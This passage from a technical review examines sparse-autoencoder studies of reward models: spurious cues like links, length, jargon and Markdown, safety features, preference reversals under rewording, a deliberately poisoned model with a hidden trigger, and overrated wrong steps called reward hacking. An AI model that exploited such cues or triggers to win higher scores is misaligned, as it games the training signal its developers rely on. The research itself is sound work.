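The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, which is the penalty a Bradley-Terry model would learn if it had no other information about the responses. The data support a large penalty for web addresses, perhaps because the assistants that wrote the responses often made up their links. The data support only a small penalty for "I don't know", and the measured effect of 1.23 is nearly four times as large. This measurement comes from a single example at the top of a ranked list, and the feature may also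 respond to other text, so the typical effect could be much smaller. Still, it suggests that the model may have learned a stronger penalty than its data support.

Inconsistent labels do not explain the penalty on web addresses well, because random errors would weaken a pattern of 940 against 199 rather than create one. Such errors could help explain why the model separates the two responses so poorly, but estimates of the error rate in HH vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates it at 39 per cent, using software that flags suspicious labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) selected the 450 most suspicious of 8,552 test pairs and used three language models to check their labels. One model marked 191 of the labels as wrong. At least two models agreed on 118 of these, and all three agreed on 38.

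Pairs can also be hard to separate even when the label is correct. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) notes that HH has many more pairs of similar responses than the other datasets it examines. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH, also found quality problems and a failure to settle what "harmless" should mean.

Riggs reported that the GPT-J model scored chosen responses an average of 1.04 higher than rejected ones over the whole dataset, and 1.36 higher without the first 20,000 pairs, which were not part of its training. If both averages are right, the average gap on those 20,000 pairs must be about −1.1, so the model scored the rejected responses higher on average. Either it did very badly outside its training data or the two averages come from different samples.

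Better models still respond to surface cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models preferred the version of a response with exaggerated length in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for people. For jargon, the figures were 48 and 21 per cent. Fine-tuning on counterfactual examples reduced the models' preferences to 45 and 23 per cent and lowered performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by only about 0.9 per cent, so most of the models' accuracy did not depend on the cues. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studies biases in five reward models, including the one that ranked first on RewardBench's successor. Riggs was probably right that a stronger model wouldn't have this particular set of features, but the general problem that gwern raised remains in better models.

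### Whether the edited prompts only show failure on unusual text

Nostalgebraist raised a subtler objection, asking what happens inside the model on the hundreds of training pairs that go against each cue, such as the 199 in which only the preferred response has a link. The cue's feature could mislead the model, other features could outweigh it, or it could be inactive because it depends on more than the cue. If the model handles these pairs well, its judgements on normal text may be much subtler than the edited prompts suggest, and the prompts would only show that it fails on text unlike its training data.

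Riggs agreed that this was the most likely explanation for the thanks. As far as he knew, no assistant in the dataset thanks itself and then replies to its own thanks. The objection is weaker for "I don't know", because the jump from 4.79 to 6.02 occurred on a real response from the dataset. That pair also provides a little of the evidence nostalgebraist wanted, because the labeller preferred the response with the phrase, but the active feature still lowered its score. Nobody reported checking all the exceptions this way.

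Failure on unusual text would still be a serious fault in a reward model, because training can move a policy towards such text. Suppose that the reference model adds the thanks to one answer in 100,000 and that this raises the score by one point. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of adding the thanks by exp(10), or about 22,000, so they appear in roughly 18 per cent of its answers. Another commenter concluded that fine-tuning should change a model's output distribution only a little, which in this example means a larger β. With β at 0.5, the same one-point increase multiplies the odds by only about 7, and the thanks stay very rare.

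### What the study says about shared features

Riggs and Brinkmann guessed that reward training reuses features from pretraining, but they had no matching dictionary for GPT-J itself, so they could not test this. The features they found fit the guess but are weak evidence for it, because a dictionary trained largely on web text would contain many features for web text in any case. Recognising the parts of a link, repeated phrases and the usual reply to "thank you" would help a model predict web text, and the study also mentions features for grammar and for staying on topic. Most of the 32,000 features had no noticeable effect on the reward, as one would expect if training had left the old features in place and connected only some of them to the score.

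The study is even less informative about late divergence, because its dictionaries for later layers were poor. At layer 20, the reconstructions pointed in nearly the right direction on average, but their squared error was very large. Riggs and Brinkmann wondered whether a reward model's late activations are sums of a few features at all. A small number of tokens with very large activations could also produce this pattern, because they could dominate the squared error while barely affecting the average directional match.

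The researchers also didn't train a policy against the model. They asked why anyone should use a reward model if its features also exist in the policy. If the policy has a feature for honesty, developers could find it and hold it at a high strength, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude. That would work only if the feature had the right effect on what the policy writes, which a high reward weight doesn't establish.

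They also proposed a way to study both tasks together: one language model with two heads, one that predicts text and one that gives the reward, each with its own small set of added weights. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) had just described something similar for another purpose. Its model also has two heads, but both take the same activations as input, and the training loss is

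(1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss

where α sets how much the model must preserve its ability to generate text. The aim was a reward model that copes better with unfamiliar data. For interpretability the attraction is that any last-layer direction in such a model has two measurable effects, one on the score and one on the probability of each next token. The drawback is that the shared activations force the two tasks to use one set of features. Riggs and Brinkmann's version, with separate added weights, would leave the features more room to diverge, though it would still say little about a reward model and a policy that developers had trained apart.

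## Safety, brittle cues and reasoning errors in later reward models

Studies of newer reward models tend to start from one property of the scores and look for the features behind it. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for features related to safety. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for features involved when a change of wording reverses the model's preference. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) looks for features in process reward models for mathematics that accompany high scores for wrong steps.

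| | Safety | Rewording | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion parameters | Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
| Layer | Three quarters of the way through | 12, with checks at 4, 20 and 28 | One dictionary for every layer |
| Training text for the dictionary | 100 million tokens of web text, then safety pairs | About 16 million tokens of conversations about harmful requests | 18,000 worked solutions to school and competition problems |
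| Features in the dictionary | 16,384 | 16,384 | Eight times the width of the stream |
| Basis for picking features | More activity on chosen or on rejected responses, then a rating by GPT-4o | Unusual activity after rewording | Different activity on highly scored wrong steps |

### Features that separate safe from unsafe responses

Shi, Xie and colleagues trained the reward models from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models, using about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. The second stage of autoencoder training used only the last token of each sentence in those pairs. This token is usually a punctuation mark, and the researchers expected its activation to represent the meaning of the whole sentence.

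They then added up each feature's strength over all the chosen responses (a⁺) and all the rejected ones (a⁻), and computed

s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

where C is the average of a⁺ + a⁻ over all features. C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with a total strength of 3 on chosen responses and 0 on rejected ones gets 0.03 instead of 1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, looked at the text on which the top features were active and rated each one's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 features with a rating of 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters agreed exactly on more than 80 per cent and never differed by more than two points.

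The features respond to refusals of illegal requests, personal data, stereotypes, insults and hacking, among other things. Their signs are harder to interpret. The top feature, number 1472, has an s of 0.59, so its total strength on chosen responses is at least 3.8 times that on rejected ones. But GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Perhaps it responds to the harmful subject, which a refusal often names. Conversely, feature 11702 is active on text about avoiding violence and showing respect, but it counts as unsafe because it is more active on rejected responses. In one example, the rejected response declines to give tips for a video game. The sign therefore depends on which responses the labellers preferred, and a feature with a positive sign need not represent anything safe.

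With these signs, Shi, Xie and colleagues gave every preference pair a safety score. For each response they subtracted the strengths of the negative features from those of the positive ones and divided by the response's length. The pair's score is the chosen response's result minus the rejected one's. To test the scores, they swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data and measured accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench. These are the results with 5 per cent of the labels swapped:

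| Pairs with swapped labels | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Picked by the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Picked by the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping 0.5 per cent of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1 per cent but barely changed its chat accuracy. The features identify pairs that matter mainly for safety.

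This result also bears on the doubt raised about the GPT-J study, where reading the examples might work as well as using an autoencoder. Shi, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, score the pairs directly. Swapping the 5 per cent it picked left safety at 91.9 and lowered chat to 76.8. The features did much better than direct reading in this case, although a small language model with a single prompt is not a very strong reader.

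Removing the lowest-scoring pairs helped less. Removing 4 per cent worked best, raising safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Chat accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points. With random pairs removed instead, the smaller model's safety accuracy varied between 91.2 and 93.0 depending on the share removed, so part of its gain could be noise.

Both tests change the data but not the features, so a feature could identify safety pairs very well even if the reward head ignored it. In the only direct test, which is small, Shi, Xie and colleagues multiplied the strength of feature 3389 by five. This feature is active on refusals and on text that discourages violence. The scores of the chosen responses in 20 safety pairs rose by 1.04 on average. If the score responds roughly in proportion, the feature normally contributes about a quarter of that, or 0.26,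 enough to turn an even choice into one of 56 to 44. They report the effect on a rejected response for only one pair, where it was zero. In 20 ordinary chat pairs, the chosen scores rose by just 0.02, evidently because the feature is almost inactive in chat. The test therefore can't show what the feature would do there if something activated it.

### Preferences that reverse when the wording changes

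Trivial edits can reverse a good reward model's preferences. In an example from Meta's *reWordBench* (2025), a reward model with a leading score on RewardBench reverses its preference after a change of only a few words. The researchers train the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halves the loss of accuracy on a difficult part of the benchmark and does not require interpretability.

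Liu, Chen and colleagues wanted to find the cause inside the model and correct it without retraining. They altered the text in three ways that they regard as preserving its meaning: paraphrasing the responses, adding a remark about quality to each response, and inserting a hidden trigger into the prompt without changing the responses. The trigger works on only one of their four reward models, one that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the successor to the Skywork model described earlier, correctly ranked 61.9 per cent of the original pairs in their harmlessness test. Paraphrasing reversed 41 per cent of those correct preferences, and added remarks reversed 36 per cent. The researchers searched for edits that would reverse preferences, so casual rewording would reverse far fewer.

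Liu, Chen and colleagues propose that reward models rely on unstable features, which help to predict preferences but are brittle when the wording changes. They define stability by how much rewording shifts the difference in a feature's strength between the preferred response and the other one. For example, if a feature has a strength of 2.0 on the preferred response and 0.5 on the other, the difference is 1.5. The feature is stable if the difference stays near 1.5 after the rewording and unstable if it drops to −1.0. Formally, a feature is stable if the normalised shift in this difference is below a small threshold ε and unstable if it exceeds a large threshold E, so many features can be neither.

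The definition of instability doesn't include the score, so a feature with no reward weight can be as unstable as one that decides the outcome. Instability isn't always a fault either, because a feature for warnings should activate when someone adds a warning. The added remarks are a borderline case, since a sentence that calls an answer harmful adds information even if the answer itself is unchanged.

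### Detecting altered text from features and from raw activations

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) released the gated autoencoders they trained for *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation*. They also trained a small neural network to tell original pairs from altered ones, using the difference between the two responses' autoencoder features at layer 12 as input. A second network of the same design used raw activations instead.

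For paraphrases on the Skywork Llama model, the network that used features was right 94.6 per cent of the time, while the one that used raw activations was right 50.9 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. For added remarks, the figures were 93.9 and 68.9 per cent. The gaps were larger on harmlessness data than on questions about common misconceptions, where the figures for paraphrases were 85.3 per cent with features and 68.1 per cent with raw activations.

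An encoder computes its features from the activation, so it can't add information, but it can make the information easier to find. Subtraction may also favour the features in this comparison. Very different pairs of activations can have the same raw difference, whereas two sparse lists of features overlap so little that most of each list remains after subtraction. Giving the second network both raw activations separately would show how much this matters.

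The detectors also learned something about how the researchers had made the altered text. GPT-4o wrote the training paraphrases, and accuracy fell from 94.6 to 72.5 per cent on paraphrases by Claude, still well above the 53.5 per cent from raw activations. On newly worded remarks it fell from 93.9 to 83.1 per cent. The altered pairs were also limited to those whose preference had reversed, so a detector could do well by recognising paraphrased text in general, without distinguishing the paraphrases that mislead the reward model.

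### Suppressing features or adding a correction

Liu, Chen and colleagues tried two repairs. The first picks the 200 features with the most unusual activity on altered text and suppresses them whenever the reward model runs. The second leaves the model alone and adds a learned term to its score:

r′ = r + v·g + k

Here g is the normalised list of feature strengths, v holds one learned weight per feature, and k is a constant. Training pushes the corrected scores of an altered pair back into the right order, with a gap of at least 1, and penalises any correction to an unaltered pair. The reward head of Zhang and colleagues also weights features directly, but this design keeps the original score.

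The table gives the Skywork Llama model's results on harmlessness data, in per cent. The last column is accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test on which the unmodified model scores 87.0.

| Repair | Alteration | Reversed preferences restored | Correct preferences kept | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Paraphrase | 29.5 | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Suppression | Added remark | 25.2 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
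| Learned correction | Paraphrase | 20.5 | 93.8 | 87.1 |
| Learned correction | Added remark | 81.3 | 96.1 | 86.4 |

The learned correction works well for added remarks but poorly for paraphrases. It also reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary text. Among pairs the model originally ranked correctly, the paraphrase correction loses 6.2 per cent of the unaltered ones and restores 20.5 per cent of those reversed by paraphrasing. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if such reversals affect more than about 23 per cent of pairs. For added remarks the threshold is below 5 per cent. On a Skywork model made from Qwen3-4B, suppressing paraphrase features lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 83.0 to 59.6.

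Suppression is better evidence than the learned correction of how a reward model works. The learned correction adds its own weights, so it could succeed with features that the reward model never uses, whereas suppression works only if the features affect the score. As a control, Liu, Chen and colleagues suppressed 200 random features of the poisoned model. For the hidden trigger, suppressing the selected features restored 95.1 per cent of the preferences, while suppressing random ones restored 14.1 per cent. For added remarks the figures were 50.4 and 27.0 per cent, and for paraphrases they were nearly equal, at 35.4 and 34.8 per cent.

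The evidence for unstable features is strong for the trigger, fair for added remarks and absent for paraphrases, where the study found a way to recognise altered text but not the features that mislead the model. When Liu, Chen and colleagues traced the feature activity back to individual words, they reliably found the trigger and the added phrases, but for paraphrases the activity was spread thinly across the text. *One Bias After Another* similarly divides the faults of reward models into some that a linear intervention corrects and others that it does not.

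All these results come from fixed pairs of responses, and *Reward Bias Substitution* gives a reason to test reward models in other ways too. It tests a published correction that removes the correlation between length and reward on a fixed set of responses. But when the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several responses, the length bias returned in three of four leading reward models. In another experiment, a length penalty during training shortened a policy's responses but made the policy overconfident, and its factual accuracy fell.

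### High scores for wrong steps in mathematics

Song, Song and colleagues tested their correction in a search that uses step scores to select partial solutions. Scoring every step lets the search abandon bad attempts early. A policy proposes eight possible next steps, and the search keeps the four highest-scoring partial solutions, so a wrong step with a high score can push out a correct one. In one of their examples, a step that scores 0.827 states that two lines with slopes of 2 and −2 are perpendicular, which would require the slopes to multiply to −1.

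They call such cases reward hacking and report that these account for 49.5 per cent of all errors. In each case, the reward model scores a mistake too highly and the search then selects it. The term "reward hacking" is a little loose here, because nobody had trained the policies against this score.

To find the features responsible, Song, Song and colleagues divided steps into two groups: wrong steps with high scores, and everything else. For each feature they computed a t-statistic, the difference in average strength between the groups divided by the standard error of that difference, and kept features with values above 4 or below −4. Figures for layer 16 show that some of these features have clearly separated distributions. But in a large sample, a difference too small to matter can also pass this test. The groups also differ in both correctness and score, because "everything else" includes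 correct steps and wrong steps with low scores. A feature could therefore pass because it accompanies high scores, whether the step is right or wrong. Comparing wrong and correct steps with equally high scores would have ruled this out.

### The adjustment formula

The correction borrows a formula from causal inference, the backdoor adjustment. Song, Song and colleagues assume that some property Z, such as a stock phrase or the length of a step, affects both how people or policies write solutions and how annotators label them. Z then makes steps look better than their logic deserves. To remove its influence, they average the score over all values of Z:

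adjusted score of x = Σ (score of x with Z set to z) · P(z)

P(z) is the share of all steps on which the feature has strength z, estimated by sorting the strengths into bins. For each bin, the method sets the feature to the bin's midpoint, rebuilds the activation from the edited features and runs the rest of the reward model.

In an invented example, a feature has a strength of 0 on 70 per cent of steps, 1 on 20 per cent and 2 on 10 per cent. A wrong step with strength 2 scores 0.90, but would score 0.75 at strength 1 and 0.60 at strength 0. Its adjusted score is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.66. A correct step without the feature scores 0.64, but would score 0.76 at strength 1 and 0.88 at strength 2. Its adjusted score is 0.69, so it now scores higher than the wrong step.

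If the score changes by a constant amount q per unit of the feature, the whole procedure reduces to

adjusted score = score + q · (average strength − actual strength)

For the wrong step, this again gives 0.90 + 0.15 × (0.4 − 2) = 0.66. The adjustment then amounts to setting the feature to its average instead of zero, which partly avoids the objection that zero has no special meaning.

The causal interpretation is less secure than the arithmetic. In statistics, a backdoor adjustment compares cases that have the same X but different Z. Here the text of a step determines the feature's strength, so identical steps never differ in strength, and the method has to use edited activations in place of the missing cases. The adjustment also assumes that the feature carries no information about correctness. If a tidy layout really did make errors less likely, averaging it away would discard useful evidence.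 When the test selects several features, the published formula sets them all to the same value z, although their strengths would naturally vary separately.

### What the adjustment gains

Song, Song and colleagues tested the adjustment on both reward models with three policies and two sets of problems, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations. The average rose from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent on MATH, with gains of 2.0 to 3.6 points, and from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent on GSM8K, with gains of 0.3 to 2.9 points. Switching to a better reward model can help more than the adjustment. With the smallest policy on MATH, adjusting Math-Shepherd raised accuracy from 40.1 to 43.7 per cent, while switching to the unadjusted Qwen reward model raised it to 46.6 per cent.

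Changing the selected features lowered the scores of overrated wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and barely affected other steps. Changing random features had almost no effect on either group. This is decent evidence that the selected features influence the score, and suggests that errors in reconstructing the activation did not cause the change. The researchers report this control only for scores, so there is no matching comparison for the gain in accuracy.

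It is doubtful that these are features in the usual sense. At layer 16 of Math-Shepherd, about 3,600 were active on an average token, compared with 64 in the safety dictionary. The activation vector has 4,096 entries, so this description is barely sparse, and its individual parts need not mean anything. Song, Song and colleagues plot how strongly the selected features respond in each group of steps but do not identify what any of them responds to, so the stock phrases and preferred layouts in their explanation remain a hypothesis.

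### Comparison with features from language models

Only the safety study names enough features to compare their content with that of features in other models. Its features for insults, cybercrime and stereotypes resemble those for hateful language, scams and insecure code in the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. None of the safety study's listed features is obviously specific to a model that judges responses, as a feature for one answer being better than another would be. This fits the view that reward training reuses existing features, but the list may simply reflect the subjects that safety data discuss.

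None of the teams ran the same analysis, on the same text, on the model from which its reward model was made. Each team would have needed that matched control to settle the question.

*SAFER* compares its autoencoder with a "pretrained" one, but this comparison doesn't show what reward training changed. Shi, Xie and colleagues trained the second autoencoder only on web text, and it was less effective with small numbers of swapped labels. Its activations also came from the reward model, so the test shows only the benefit of training on safety text. With 5 per cent of labels swapped, features from later layers of the smaller model did more damage. Safety accuracy fell to 80.1 per cent with features from layer 4 and to 63.4 per cent with features from layer 16, the last. Late divergence would predict that pattern, but so would an ordinary language model whose later layers represent the meaning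 of a response more clearly. The starting model was also an instruction-tuned Llama that already refused harmful requests, so even a feature missing from the original pretrained model might not come from the reward training.

A control for the rewording study would run the same detector on the underlying language model. If it recognised paraphrases equally well there, its success would reflect how language models represent edited text, not a weakness of reward models. In the study, detection worked slightly better in the earlier layers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) likewise found signals of bias mainly in early-layer neurons. Reward models probably inherit much of what those layers do from the underlying language model, but neither result establishes this.

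The hidden trigger is an exception. Its effect on the score must have come from the poisoned preference data, since a normal language model would not favour a response because of the trigger. But the feature that recognises the trigger could easily have existed before reward training and be shared with the language model. Suppressing the feature in the reward model alone can't establish whether it is shared or new.

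Qwen's process reward model for mathematics started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Song, Song and colleagues also used as a policy. They could have run the same dictionary on both models and checked whether the features behind overrated steps are active when the policy writes those steps. Without that comparison, their results cannot show whether the reward model learned these features from its step labels or already had them. There is some reason to expect that it already had them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* argues that reward models inherit representations from the language models they start as, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, predict preferences well from a language model's features without training a full reward model.

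## Whether features learned from a base model still work in a reward model

Running a base model's dictionary on a reward model takes little compute and lets researchers compare the two. If the dictionary describes both models equally well and its features affect the score, reward training has at least not replaced those features. Researchers found in 2024 that dictionaries usually transfer from a base model to its chat version, and reusing them is now common. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to fine-tuned versions.

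*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, suggests why features learned from a base model can still work after fine-tuning. The tuning may mostly re-weight old features and add some chat-specific ones that matter less for predicting the next token. Reward models call for caution, because a feature that hardly affects the next token could still have a large effect on the score.

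Three methods use a language model's features in a reward model. Sun and colleagues edit existing reward models with SteerRM, Zhang and colleagues build a new kind of reward model called SARM, and Liu, Li and colleagues build a much smaller one called SparseRM.

| | SteerRM | SARM | SparseRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that processes the text | A finished reward model | The lower half of a Llama model, retrained on preferences | An instruction-tuned model, left unchanged |
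| Source of the dictionary | The base model | The Llama model before reward training | The base model or its instruction-tuned version |
| What the researchers train on preferences | Nothing | The lower half and the reward head | A small network that gives the score |

### Whether reward training spoils the dictionary in later layers

Sun and colleagues applied public dictionaries for base Llama 3.1 8B, which have 131,072 features per layer, to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as it processed real user queries. In layers 0 to 9, the mean squared error of the reconstruction ranged from about 0.00006 to 0.004, and 34 to 50 features were active. Replacing the original activation with the reconstruction changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. After layer 9, the error grew by orders of magnitude, the number of active features jumped erratically, and the score changes varied widely.

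Even in the early layers, the score changes are not obviously small, because a one-point gap between two responses corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. A change that affects both responses equally would leave that gap unchanged, but Sun and colleagues report only the change for single responses.

They conclude that the later layers hold patterns specific to the reward model, probably because of reward training. A control in their appendix suggests otherwise. They ran the dictionaries on base Llama 3.1 8B, with queries from the same source, and write that the error and the number of active features "closely match" those on the reward model. If the match extends to the later layers, the dictionaries do just as badly there on the base model they were trained on, so reward training cannot be the reason.

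The base model is an incomplete control because it has no reward score to compare with the erratic score changes. Sun and colleagues also didn't test the instruction-tuned Llama that Skywork's developers turned into the reward model, so any real difference between the base model and the reward model could have come from the instruction tuning.

Larger activations are a simpler explanation for much of the error. Residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth. If a vector is ten times as long and the dictionary misses the same proportion of it, the squared error is a hundred times as large. A few tokens with extreme activations can raise the average error further. Dividing the error by the variance of the activations at each layer would correct for the general growth in vector length.

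In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used such a measure on six base models and their chat versions, including Llama 3.1 8B. They tested layers at about 35, 55 and 75 per cent of the depth, all beyond layer 9 in a 32-layer model. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent. The dictionaries still worked at all three depths. Reward training could still change the later layers more than chat training does, but the failure after layer 9 is poor evidence for this.

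A dictionary's error on a new model can make transfer look like a failure unless it is compared with the error on the base model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that, for the smaller Gemma 2 model, a base-model dictionary added 0.886 to the chat model's prediction loss, only 0.023 more than the 0.863 it added to the base model's.

### How SteerRM finds and suppresses formatting features

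Sun and colleagues wanted to stop reward models from favouring Markdown, which is used to format text with headings, lists and bold. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown, then copy each one without the markup, keeping the wording the same. Filtering left 500 pairs, split equally between chat, reasoning, mathematics and code.

For each pair they averaged a feature's strength over all the tokens except special markers, and subtracted the plain version's average from the formatted version's. They then took the mean and the variance of this difference over the 500 pairs, rescaled both to lie between 0 and 1, and computed

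feature score = mean / (variance + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3 gets a score of about 2. A weaker but steadier one, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.05, gets about 8. They kept the ten highest-scoring features from layers 0 to 9.

Most of the top 100 candidates came from layers 1 to 3. One feature in layer 0 is active on double asterisks in almost any context, another in layer 1 on headings and code blocks, and one in layer 3 on the symbols that separate comments in code. The formula may exaggerate how shallow these features are, because doubling a feature's strength doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, which halves the score. It therefore gives lower scores to features in later layers if their strengths are larger, as they would be if the dictionaries don't correct for longer vectors in those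 layers.

Sun and colleagues suppress the ten features by encoding the activations at each layer that contains one, setting those features' strengths to zero, decoding the rest and passing the result to the next layer. This also discards whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. They don't report a run that reconstructs the activations without suppressing any features, so their results combine the effects of removing the features and of imperfect reconstruction.

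### What suppression does to accuracy

The test, RM-Bench, pairs correct with incorrect responses in different styles. The correct response is better formatted in the Easy split, the two are formatted the same in the Normal split, and the incorrect response is better formatted in the Hard split. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after suppressing features chosen separately for each reward model.

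| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| Made from base Llama | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| Made from Llama Instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
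| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard split but fell by 5.1 on the Easy split and 1.0 on the Normal split. Overall accuracy rose by only about half a point, and it fell in two of the six models. The models judged badly formatted answers more fairly but lost a shortcut that often gave the right result.

Imperfect reconstruction alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. Random errors would pull every figure towards 50 per cent, so they would lower the Normal figure and could not raise the Hard figure well above 50, where it rose in Skywork and URM. But the ten features account for only part of the preference for formatting, because the average gap between the Easy and Hard splits shrank by only about 30 per cent, from 41.9 to 29.5 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in style other than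 Markdown.

The gains also depend on which features the search selects. Searching with 100 pairs instead of 500 selected six of the same ten features in Skywork, but the gain on the Hard split fell from 9.2 to 1.4 points. Searching with 500 pairs from RM-Bench itself selected seven of the ten and the gain was 13.2 points, although this search used text from the test.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reward model made from Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's dictionaries. Accuracy rose from 39.1 to 44.8 per cent on the Hard split, fell from 87.6 to 83.3 on the Easy split, and barely changed on the Normal split, from 68.2 to 68.1. This model is a favourable case for reusing a base model's dictionary, because it is one of the reward models described earlier whose training constrains the hidden activations to improve generalisation.

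They also tested politeness instead of formatting. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong response in 200 pairs about mathematics and code lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent, a net loss of only nine correctly judged pairs. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0 per cent, a net gain of ten.

### Whether the sparse features were necessary

As a comparison, Sun and colleagues tried to remove the bias without the dictionary. At each layer, they computed the average difference between the activations of the formatted and plain responses, and subtracted it from the activations of every response. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 per cent. They conclude that removing the bias requires sparse features, because the average difference mixes formatting with information about content.

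The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If h₁ is the activation of the formatted response and h₂ that of the plain one, then

(h₁ − d) − (h₂ − d) = h₁ − h₂

so at the first layer where the method subtracts d, the difference between the two responses stays exactly the same. Meanwhile the plain response loses a formatting component that it never had, which can push it into a state the reward model doesn't normally reach. The residual stream carries this shift forward, and the next layer's subtraction adds to it.

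Skywork's results look like an overcorrection. Its accuracy was 20.8 per cent on the Easy split and 81.5 per cent on the Hard split, so it now chose the plain response about four times out of five, whether that response was right or wrong. Accuracy on the Normal split fell to 54.0 per cent, so the model also lost most of its ability to judge content. A fairer baseline would remove from each activation only its own component along d, or subtract a smaller multiple of d. Without such a baseline, the experiment shows only that this particular subtraction fails, and a simple method without an autoencoder might still work.

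### The same ten features in five other reward models

The best evidence for shared directions comes from another test, in which Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in Skywork and suppressed them in the other five reward models. The table compares the resulting change in accuracy, in points, with the change from suppressing each model's own features.

| Reward model | Easy, own features | Easy, Skywork's features | Hard, own features | Hard, Skywork's features |
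|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | −6.7 | −11.9 | +7.4 | +8.6 |
| URM | −5.6 | −11.2 | +7.3 | +14.2 |
| Made from base Llama | −4.2 | −13.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| Made from Llama Instruct | −3.6 | −14.8 | +6.3 | +8.2 |
| Tulu 3 | −5.5 | −37.7 | +10.3 | +28.4 |

Tulu 3 changed the most, with its accuracy rising from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent on the Hard split and falling from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent on the Easy split, so good formatting now counted slightly against a response. Accuracy on the Normal split also fell, from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent, so either the features had carried some information that Tulu 3 used to judge content, or the intervention damaged something else.

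Sun and colleagues attribute the results to formatting features that the models share but that contribute differently to each model's score. This matches the earlier hypothetical example of a bold-text feature with the same direction in two reward models but different effects. The models already differ in how much they rely on formatting before any intervention. The gap between the Easy and Hard splits is 30.2 points for URM and 58.0 for Tulu 3.

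This explanation fits less well with the result for Skywork itself, where suppressing the features lowered accuracy on the Easy split by only 5.0 points, less than in any of the five other models. QRM and URM should resemble Skywork most, because their developers made them by training Skywork reward models further, yet their accuracy fell by more than twice as much. They may rely more on these features, or the borrowed dictionary may reconstruct some models worse than others. Measuring accuracy with reconstruction alone would separate the two explanations.

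These reward models unsurprisingly share formatting features, since they all descend from Llama 3.1 8B, which needed such features to predict Markdown. Even a reward model whose labellers didn't care about formatting would probably inherit the features and give them no weight. Finding them in six reward models is therefore weak evidence about how reward models judge responses. The suppression results show that the scores also depend on these features.

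Shared features in such early layers are consistent with both the reuse view and the late-divergence view. The experiments also don't cover more abstract properties, such as whether an answer is honest or complete.

### A reward model built on a fixed encoder

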